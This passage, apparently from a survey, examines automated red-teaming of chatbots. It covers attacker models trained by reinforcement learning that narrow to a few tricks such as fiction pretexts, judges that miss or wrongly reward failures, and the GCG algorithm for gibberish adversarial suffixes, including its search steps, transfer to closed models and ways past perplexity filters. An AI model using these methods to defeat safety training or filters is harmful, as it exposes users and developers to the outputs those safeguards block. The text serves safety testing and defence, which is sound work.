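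A pass/fail reward may not prevent this. It gives all successful questions the same reward, and under the formula, two questions with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at any b, so a weak penalty would just filter out the failures. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent that filtered distribution exactly, and that training then drifts towards a few outputs that always pass. A stronger penalty also has a drawback, because it keeps the attacker close to its original distribution of questions. If small talk also succeeded 90% of the time, it would stay 90 times as common as invisibility, whatever the value of b.

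DeepMind's loss mixes the two terms a little differently:

loss = α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss).

Dividing by 1 − α gives a penalty weight of b = α/(1 − α), or 0.67 for α = 0.4 and 0.43 for α = 0.3. These are much larger than 0.1, but DeepMind's rewards were larger too. The reward was −ln(1 − q), which is 0.7 when the judge is 50% sure that a reply is offensive, 4.6 when it is 99% sure, and has no upper limit. If two questions start out equally common, but replies to one score 99% and replies to the other score 50%, the optimal attacker asks the higher-scoring question about 350 times as often at α = 0.4 and about 9,200 times as often at α = 0.3. This calculation is rough, because the training algorithm also rescaled its estimates of reward and may not have reached the optimum, but it helps explain why a small change in α made the questions much more repetitive.

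Other attackers have collapsed in the same way. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained attackers with an extra reward for varied prompts. When they removed it, an attacker aimed at GPT-3 wrote the identical prompt in 61 of 100 samples. Another, aimed at the smaller GPT-2-xl, wrote almost nothing but the words "would" and "you" and never got a toxic reply, so an attacker can collapse without finding a good attack. Two Microsoft studies in 2026 measured how attackers' prompts narrow during training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, say that giving the attacker ready-made opening questions also makes it less prone to collapse.

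### Questions the attacker rarely asks

Even without reinforcement learning, an attacker model mostly generates questions that its training text makes likely, and Perez and colleagues acknowledge that biases in that text limit the variety of those questions. Their main remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions. Suppose some kind of question makes up one in 100,000 of the attacker's output and succeeds one time in ten. Half a million questions would include about five of that kind, and the chance that none would succeed is roughly 60%. With five million questions, that chance falls below 1%. Generating more questions therefore helps with rare kinds, but even five million would probably not include a kind that the attacker writes once in a billion tries.

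Using several attacker models may work better than sampling one for longer. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Researchers still dispute how alike models are in general. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises earlier work for comparing models' answers with a weak baseline.

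The choice of attacker can reverse a comparison between targets. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) repeats one of DeepMind's bias tests on four chatbots, using seven attacker models that each wrote 1,000 question templates. When the results from all seven attackers were taken together, Llama3-8B was the chatbot most easily led into toxic replies about women, but with Mistral-7B as the only attacker, it looked like the safest of the four.

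Testers can also steer the attacker by changing its prompt. Perez and colleagues changed the heading of the list to ask for questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one. In one reply the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own, and in another it gave a real person's mobile number. In another test, the attacker extended a list of groups of people to 10,000 names so that the researchers could see which groups the chatbot insulted most. It was especially offensive about some majority groups, such as white men. But as with code in Anthropic's campaign, people had to think of testing for phone numbers and insults to groups before the attacker could be used to do it.

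Some failures also take more than one question to elicit. When the attacker held whole conversations with the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

### Failures the judge cannot see

Perez and colleagues also used a program to search the chatbot's replies to the same half a million questions for runs of 13 consecutive words that appeared in Gopher's training data. It found 1,709 replies with copied text, and in 821 of them the copied words appeared only once in the training set. One reply repeated a blogger's favourite books as if they were the chatbot's own. The attacker had already triggered these failures, but the testers would have missed them if they had used only the original judge, a classifier for offensive language that wasn't designed to detect copying.

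With zero-shot questions, a failure that the judge misses goes uncounted. With the few-shot and supervised methods, it also has little or no chance of becoming an example for the attacker to imitate. Reinforcement learning makes the gap wider by training the attacker to avoid such failures. Suppose the judge in the earlier example can't recognise the offensive replies to questions about invisibility, the target's worst weakness, and always gives them a reward of zero. At b = 0.1, the share of these questions then falls from 1% to 0.2%. With a good judge, it would have risen to 95%.

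Judges can miss whole families of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a persuasion-based jailbreak that never succeeded on any model under a judge that only searches for certain phrases. Under another judge, it succeeded up to 43% of the time, even on GPT models. In another of their examples, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, so which model appears more vulnerable depends on the judge.

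A judge can also reward attacks that don't work. Casper and colleagues used an existing dataset of true and false claims to train a judge of falsehood, then trained an attacker to make GPT-3 say false things. The judge classed 95% of the resulting text as false, but the text had no apparent tendency to be false. Much of it was toxic or described violent events, and made no claim that could be true or false. The judge had no label for such text, so the attacker learned to produce it. The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new judge on these labels. An attacker trained with this judge produced text about American politics that resembled misinformation. The new judge classed 74% of it as false, but this was the same judge that had rewarded the attacker.

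When the researchers used DeepMind's judge to rate the attacker's questions, it flagged far too many. In its training data, a human attacker always spoke first, so remarks in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the judge had learned to use position as a clue. The researchers put "Hello" before each question to move it to second place, and the share of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

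Newer judges are still unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open models. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of the replies and did little better than chance. They would probably do better on ordinary replies, because these were hard cases that had already convinced one judge. People didn't label any replies that the first judge had passed as safe, so nobody can count the harmful replies it missed, which matter most for coverage.

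Casper and colleagues argue that red-teaming with a ready-made classifier adds little, because a developer could simply use the same classifier to filter the model's training data or output. This goes somewhat too far, because red-teaming can also help researchers find out why a model fails. DeepMind's attacks led the researchers to an offensive joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, and to the model's tendency to play along with questions that have offensive premises. An output filter might have blocked the replies without revealing either cause. But the argument does apply to failures the classifier has not learned to recognise, because neither the filter nor the attacker would find them.

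### How the human attacks differed

The human questions succeeded about as often as those of the mildest reinforcement-learning attacker, but more than a third of them were offensive themselves. DeepMind's figures imply that inoffensive questions caused only about 26% of the failures that people found, compared with 84% of those the zero-shot attacker found. Users could run into most of the zero-shot attacker's failures by accident, because they came from ordinary questions.

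The chatbot's offensive replies also contained new subjects. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them didn't appear anywhere in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. In a similar list drawn from the attacker model's questions, 35 of the 100 phrases never appeared in anything the human attackers wrote. The researchers took this as evidence that machine attacks complement human ones. The comparison favours the machine, though, because it had half a million questions and the people had been attacking other chatbots. The researchers also didn't count how many of the human attackers' successful phrases the machine had missed.

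*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tests attacker models that imitate different people, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. These personas can make the attacks more varied, but some are stereotypes, and they fall far short of real people's expertise and experience.

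## Narrowing measured during training: two Microsoft studies of 2026

DeepMind compared its attackers after training, which shows how repetitive each one became but not how that happened. Two Microsoft studies from 2026 examined how attackers become repetitive during training, using newer models and a training method called GRPO. The first trained attackers that were very successful against GPT-4.1 but kept reusing the same few stories. The second measured how much variety an attacker lost after each update.

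### How GRPO trains an attacker

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attacker models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attack with others that the attacker wrote for the same request. The attacker writes a group of attacks (eight, in the single-message version), the target answers each one, and a judge turns each answer into a reward r. Training then uses the attack's advantage:

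A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the attack's words more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of the eight attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, these become +0.58 and −1.73. Once the attacker has a trick that usually works, the penalty for trying something else and failing is therefore three times as large as before. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the group even if the eight attacks are near copies. Like DeepMind's reward, the formula does not favour a new attack over an old one that works equally well.

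The actual rewards were finer-grained than 1 or 0. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge during training, and rated how well the answer fitted the request, how harmful it was and how detailed it was. A second reward depended on a rating of the attacker's own prompt. For the final tests, the researchers used a separate classifier.

The best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could send up to five messages per conversation, succeeded on 90% of test requests from AdvBench and 91% from HarmBench, two public lists of harmful requests. Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded on 59% and 60%. The trained attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models that it had not attacked during training.

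### Varied wording, one strategy

During training, the attacker's choice of words became less random. Researchers measure this randomness as entropy. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has probability 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published ways to stop entropy from falling. The first adds a reward for entropy in the attacker's first five tokens, where the strategy of an attack usually becomes clear. The second rescales each token's effect on training to keep overall entropy roughly level. They trained three single-message attackers for 200 steps against an unchanging GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks per test request.

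| | No fix | Entropy bonus | Balanced entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised entropy by more than half, but it raised embedding distance only slightly and lowered the success rate by ten points. A somewhat larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. With no fix or with balanced entropy, the attacks almost always used the pretext of writing a thriller or crime novel, while with the bonus they sometimes used that of making a documentary or a training course.

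Entropy can rise without any new strategy because it counts wording as well. If each attack has one strategy, the entropy of whole attacks splits into two parts:

H(attack) = H(strategy) + H(wording, given the strategy).

An attacker that always uses fiction but chooses evenly among four ways to introduce the novel has a strategy entropy of zero and a wording entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. An attacker that chooses evenly among fiction, translation, computer code and false authority, with one fixed wording for each, has the same total entropy. A bonus on total entropy therefore rewards both equally, and rewording the novel is the safer way to earn it because the novel already works.

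Bullwinkel and colleagues also regard the documentaries and training courses as surface variations. That is debatable, because they read samples and didn't count strategies, and someone else might treat a fictional story and a false professional background as two different tricks. The case for a collapse is much clearer for the attackers without the bonus.

### Does a narrow attacker leave a weak defender?

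The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, ten steps at a time. The best defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8% before training. Its failure rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 39.3% to 24.0%, on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender struggled with these unfamiliar jailbreaks because it had been trained against a narrow range of attacks. They didn't train another defender against a more varied attacker to test this.

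He, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *PIPETTE*, using prompt injection. They ran two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same AI agents. They trained the agents to resist the successful attacks, then tested the agents against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. Against an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the agent failed 47.5% of test tasks under the strongest unfamiliar attack, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

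The more successful attacker produced the weaker agent in three of four such comparisons. But there were only 40 test tasks, so each counted for 2.5 points, and the other three differences were only one or two tasks. This is good evidence that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

To see whether narrowness was the cause, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each attacker's successful attacks, then reduced the descriptions to recurring components. Another model rated how fully these components explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As training continued, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one agent and 0.35 on the other, while PISmith's stagnated or fell. A growing collection of attacks can't lose a strategy it already contains,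 so a falling score partly reflects the measurement method. He and colleagues suspect that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones during the reduction to components.

Both attackers collapsed despite attempts to prevent it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an entropy bonus inspired by the one in PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding different text, but their attacker earned the rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

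### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce the collapse with open models and a criterion fixed in advance. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a very weak KL penalty. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and then trained. It did this twice before the defender trained once on successful attacks. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each.

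Before training and after every attacker update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. For each request b, Tava computed the average cosine distance d_b between the embeddings of those attacks. Attack Diversity Retention after update u is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where the sums run over the requests and update 0 is the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, for a score of 0.60. Since Tava compares attacks only with others for the same request, a mix of topics can't inflate the score.

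Tava counted a run as narrowed if the score and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacks still worked. None of the three runs met this test at round 4 or 8, but all three did at round 12. In the table, first-try success is the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained defender.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
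| ADR at round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR at round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR at round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, matched for attack length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success at round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Diversity rose at first in two of the runs. The first run's score rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and the second run's reached 1.66 after two. Only about 4% of attacks succeeded in these early updates, so each score was based on a handful of successes, which may be why the scores fluctuated. Anyone who checked diversity only at the start would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

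The mix of strategies also changed. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or code, fell from 53% to 16%. Fiction therefore came to dominate against both GPT-4.1 and Phi-4-mini. The two targets may share this weakness, or the Qwen attackers may just tend to write stories.

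The pooled figure of 63% combines runs that differed widely. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successes in the first, second and third runs. In the third run, invented harmless backgrounds were nearly as common, at 30%, yet this run had lost as much embedding diversity as the first.

### Testing the result

The most obvious objection is that the fall in scores partly reflects the length of the attacks. Even before training, two long attacks on the same request were typically about 0.20 apart, compared with about 0.25 for two short ones. By the end of training, attacks in the first and third runs were about twice as long as at the start, so their scores would probably have fallen somewhat even if the strategies hadn't changed. To correct for this, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by length and compared distances within each band. This raised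 the scores to between 0.68 and 0.72, so length seems to explain about a fifth of the fall. All three corrected intervals stay below 1 but extend above 0.75, and none of the runs would have met the original criterion on this measure.

This correction is incomplete for the first and third runs, because nearly all their later attacks fell in the longest band, which has no upper limit. The second run is better evidence, because its attacks grew only 16% longer and it still narrowed as much as the others.

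Tava also chose when to stop after seeing the data. Tava made that decision after update 22, when all three intervals had just fallen below 0.75, though the budget also influenced it. This timing could have helped the runs pass, because scores fluctuate. The first run, for example, scored 0.66 after update 16 and 0.83 two updates later. But scores typically changed by only about 0.05 between updates, so lucky timing can't explain a fall from 1 to about 0.62.

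The strategy labels are weaker evidence, and no person checked them. Software assigned each successful attack to the closest of seven short descriptions, using the same embedding model that produced the diversity scores, so the labels don't independently confirm those scores. An attack that combined two tricks still received only one label. The only judge was a single classifier, which may have been more likely to count answers as harmful when the requests were fictional.

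It is also unclear how much of the lost distance between attacks comes from using fewer strategies. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with known strategies, using two embedding models and two lists of strategies. Attacks on the same request were 0.35 to 0.45 apart on average when their strategies differed, and 0.28 to 0.32 apart when they shared one. By these figures, an attacker that went from using a different strategy in every attack to using the same one in all of them would still keep 71% to 81% of its original spread. A threshold of 0.75 could therefore fail to detect that change. Tava used a different embedding model, so the comparison is rough, but its scores of 0.61 to 0.63 suggest that attacks also became more alike within each strategy.

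A larger problem for measuring coverage is that ADR counts failed attacks. The untrained attackers were more varied, but across all three runs only 20 of their attacks on the 26 requests succeeded, and these fell into three of the seven families. Role play later fell from 3.9% of successes in the first three updates to 2.2% in the last three, but total successes rose from 541 to 5,616, so the number of successful role-play attacks rose from about 21 to about 124. In these runs, the trained attacker probably exposed more of the defender's weaknesses than the untrained one did, even though its attacks grew more alike. Successful claims of authority had already nearly vanished, however, and the rarer families could disappear if training continues.

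### What a changing defender does

The three runs had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the narrowing came from training the defender alongside the attacker. Tava added a comparison in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). One attacker faced a defender that kept training, another faced a defender that never changed, and a third faced a defender that kept training but learned at half the usual rate itself.

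| | Changing defender | Fixed defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

A changing defender seems to delay narrowing without preventing it. Each version ran only once, and chance differences can be large. The first two attackers had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their scores already differed by 0.16. But the delay is probably real, because the three original runs also had changing defenders, and after 12 updates their scores were between 0.70 and 0.76, well above the 0.50 for the fixed defender.

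Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening among the attacks. In the last four updates against the changing defender, a single opening accounted for 83% to 88% of attacks. The attacker had largely stopped using other openings, although attacks with them still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 62% for attacks with the dominant opening.

The changes in advantage were consistent with the earlier arithmetic. In the middle of training, attacks with the common opening had positive advantages. Later, when most attacks used that opening, its average advantage was close to zero and the other openings had negative ones. Tava didn't measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks, so the link between the advantages and those probabilities remains an inference.

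A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed during training. Even at the end, attacks on the same request shared very few such sequences, although most by then began the same way. A tester who relied on this measure would have missed the narrowing.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found a more lasting benefit from a changing defender. They trained a single model as both attacker and defender, and it learned from both roles throughout. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse, by an embedding measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The latter attacker increasingly turned unrelated requests into disinformation or social media campaigns. Tava's defender took only about 12 small training steps after every second attacker update, and more thorough training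 might have kept the attacker varied for longer. Another option is to train the attacker against several defenders at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red in 2026.

More varied attacks didn't always produce a better defender, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a failure rate of 36.6% on the DAN jailbreaks for a defender trained with Liu and colleagues' method, which used more varied attacks, and 24.0% for their own defender, which had faced a narrow attacker. The two methods differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that narrow attacks aren't the only reason a defender can be weak.

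### Attackers that are only prompted

Song and colleagues compared several trained attackers with five that only follow instructions. Those five include Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies. Before measuring embedding distance, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request, because it would otherwise dominate the result.

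On AdvBench, the prompted attackers had diversity scores of 0.21 to 0.26. SEMA, an attacker trained for success alone, scored 0.17, and another trained attacker, ADV-LLM, scored less than 0.01. But TROJail, also a trained attacker, scored 0.34, the highest of the existing attackers, so training doesn't always make an attacker less varied than a prompted one. TROJail succeeded less often, however, on only 66% of requests in ten tries against the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 97% for SEMA.

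Greater variety didn't consistently help the prompted attackers against other targets. Given ten tries per AdvBench request, Crescendo succeeded on 36% of requests against Claude Opus 4.6 and SEMA on 24%. Against GPT-5-mini, Crescendo succeeded on 18% and SEMA on 27%. These attackers use different underlying models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Comparing Tava's trained and untrained attackers is more direct because both used the same model and instructions. The untrained attacker was more varied, but its first attack succeeded on at most one of the 26 requests in any run.

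## Searching with gradients: the GCG algorithm of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds twenty tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing them until the target model complies. The result is usually gibberish that neither people nor attacker models would be likely to write, since both write attacks in more or less ordinary language. GCG needs the target's weights, but some suffixes also work on other models, and researchers have disagreed about how often.

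### What the search minimises

A refusal gives a search algorithm nothing to build on, because it doesn't show whether the last change to the attack helped. Zou and colleagues needed a score that improves gradually, so they measured how likely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. The phrase is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way will usually go on to answer. For a request x, a suffix s and a target phrase y, the loss is

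L(s) = −ln p(y | x, s) = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the phrase. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.5, the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.1% and the loss is 6.9. If each has a probability of 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 35% and the loss is about 1.05.

The phrase restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "Sure" by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues also chose not to use a complete harmful answer as the target, since most requests have many possible answers and each answer fits only one request.

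Minimising this loss is hard because text comes in whole tokens. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but a token can only be replaced with another token. The model converts tokens into continuous vectors, which are easy to optimise directly, but the optimised vectors usually don't correspond to any tokens, and public chatbots accept only text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token of an existing suffix gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options, and the model has to run once to test each.

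### One step of the search

GCG uses gradients to estimate which swaps are worth testing. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the token in use and 0s elsewhere. Real inputs contain only zeros and ones, but the model's formulas also work for values in between, so GCG can calculate how fast the loss would change as each number increases. If g_b is this rate for token b, replacing token a with token b should change the loss by roughly g_b − g_a. One backward pass through the model gives the rates for all 640,000 swaps.

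With the paper's settings, each step then goes as follows:

1. At each of the 20 positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative rates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It draws 512 of these at random, each of which changes one token.
3. It runs the model on all 512 new suffixes and computes their exact losses.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient-based estimate is reliable only for very small changes. A swap changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

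GCG tests only 0.08% of the possible swaps at each step. In a run of 500 steps it tests 256,000 suffixes, fewer than it would need to try every swap once, but this still takes a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of model evaluations for an attack optimised on two models at 513,000, and describes this as five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers need. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs.

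GCG succeeds partly because it considers every position at each step. An earlier algorithm, AutoPrompt, used the same kind of gradient but chose one position per step and tested swaps only there. With the same number of tests, AutoPrompt made Llama 2 7B produce an exact harmful sentence in 3% of cases, and GCG did so in 57%.

The gradient may contribute less than the algorithm's name suggests. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to write prompt injections for AI agents. When they replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens, but still tested many swaps and kept the best, the attacks succeeded about 33% of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. The experiment covered one model and two kinds of simulated office work, so it doesn't show that gradients are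 useless in general.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimised for one request may fail on another. To find a more general one, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target phrase, and choose swaps that lower the total. The search starts with a single request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which they found more effective than starting with the whole set. They can also add up losses from several models, which is simplest when the models divide text into the same tokens, because the gradients then refer to the same list of possible swaps.

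The GCG paper tested the method on AdvBench, a benchmark created for the purpose. When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 99 of them against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 56 against Llama 2 7B. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests and then tried on 100 new ones succeeded on 98% of the new requests against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2.

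Surprisingly, the general suffix did much better against Llama 2 than the suffixes made for individual requests. So for many of the 44 requests where the individual search failed, a working suffix probably existed and GCG didn't find it. If a tester runs GCG and finds no working suffix, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Transfer to closed models in 2023

The suffixes also worked on models they were not optimised for, and this result attracted the most concern. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They then tested all three on commercial models whose weights they had not seen, using 388 requests.

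| Target model | No suffix | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's introduction summarises these results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. A request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and the fourth suffix was the other three joined together. PaLM-2 also gave eight replies to each prompt, so an attacker had up to 32 chances per request. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2, and nearly half the requests worked on Claude 1.

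Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this helped the suffixes transfer to OpenAI's models. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the 500 optimisation steps and then declined, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the models it was optimised on. When a suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request, and nearly all of these requests then succeeded.

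### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation with the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They used a classifier to measure how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack.

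Suffixes optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised that model's own share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, and those made for Llama 2 7B didn't transfer to the 13B version. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They note that OpenAI might have patched both models in the meantime.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues mostly report whether the best of several suffixes works, while Meade and colleagues test how reliably GCG produces a working one and say explicitly that transferable suffixes may exist. An attacker needs only one suffix that works, but a tester who uses an open model in place of a closed one needs transfer to be reliable, and Meade and colleagues have the stronger evidence on reliability.

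Transfer also seems to work better from hard targets to easy ones. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) made GCG attacks on five open models and tried each set on the other four. Suffixes from every other model succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests against Vicuna, but on at most 1% against Llama 2. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found a similar asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Some of these suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. How similar two requests were in meaning only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer between them, and the suffix's effects inside the model were a better predictor.

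Testers can also miss attacks that transfer between models if they put the string in only one place. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 2 worked against Vicuna on 24% of requests when placed in the usual position, after the request. The figure rose to 73% when they also tried the same strings before the request.

### Newer models

GCG usually does worse against newer models, although the results vary widely. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports success on 5% of requests when GCG runs directly on Llama 3 8B, and 77% on Mistral. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of harmful coding requests. That study tested only 100 swaps per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original search, so a longer search might have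 succeeded more often.

Outsiders testing closed models have to rely on transfer. Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once and tried them on other models. The injections worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best set worked 7.7% of the time. These low figures show that attacks found on a small open model transfer poorly to these closed models, but they don't measure how GPT-5 would fare if OpenAI ran the search on the model's own weights.

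Better algorithms can also overturn a reassuring test result. In *Claudini*, a 2026 project, AI agents with access to the weights rewrote GCG-style algorithms and reached 80% success against OpenAI's open safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with less than 50% for the best existing method.

### Why the suffixes are unreadable

The loss depends only on the model's reply and, as *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, has no term favouring fluent text. Only a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes make sense, so a search that ignores readability will almost always produce gibberish, although Zou and colleagues found some recognisable instructions in their suffixes.

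Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, found a median perplexity of 126 for ordinary user prompts. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna averaged 287,884.

This makes them easy to block. Jain and colleagues set a filter to reject any prompt with a higher perplexity than every undisguised request in AdvBench. It caught nearly all GCG attacks on five models. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches, which is too many for a filter that blocks everything it flags. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web links and mathematics can also set off such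 filters, and that readable attacks tend to get through.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, but GCG has trouble minimising both terms. Jain and colleagues found that a small weight on perplexity got nearly all attacks past the basic filter. Only about 20% passed the version that checks short stretches of text, and by then the attacks were hardly more successful than the plain requests. Suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded more often than those of 20 (52% against 32%).

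A tester who breaks the bare model with GCG may not have broken the product, which may have a filter in front of it. Even if that filter blocks GCG's suffixes, a readable attack can still exploit the model's underlying weakness.

The suffixes are also unrealistic. A user would not type a GCG suffix by accident, unlike many of the questions in DeepMind's experiment. The suffixes can still show what a determined attacker could do, since an unreadable string is as easy to copy and paste as a readable one.

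### The limits of a fixed target phrase

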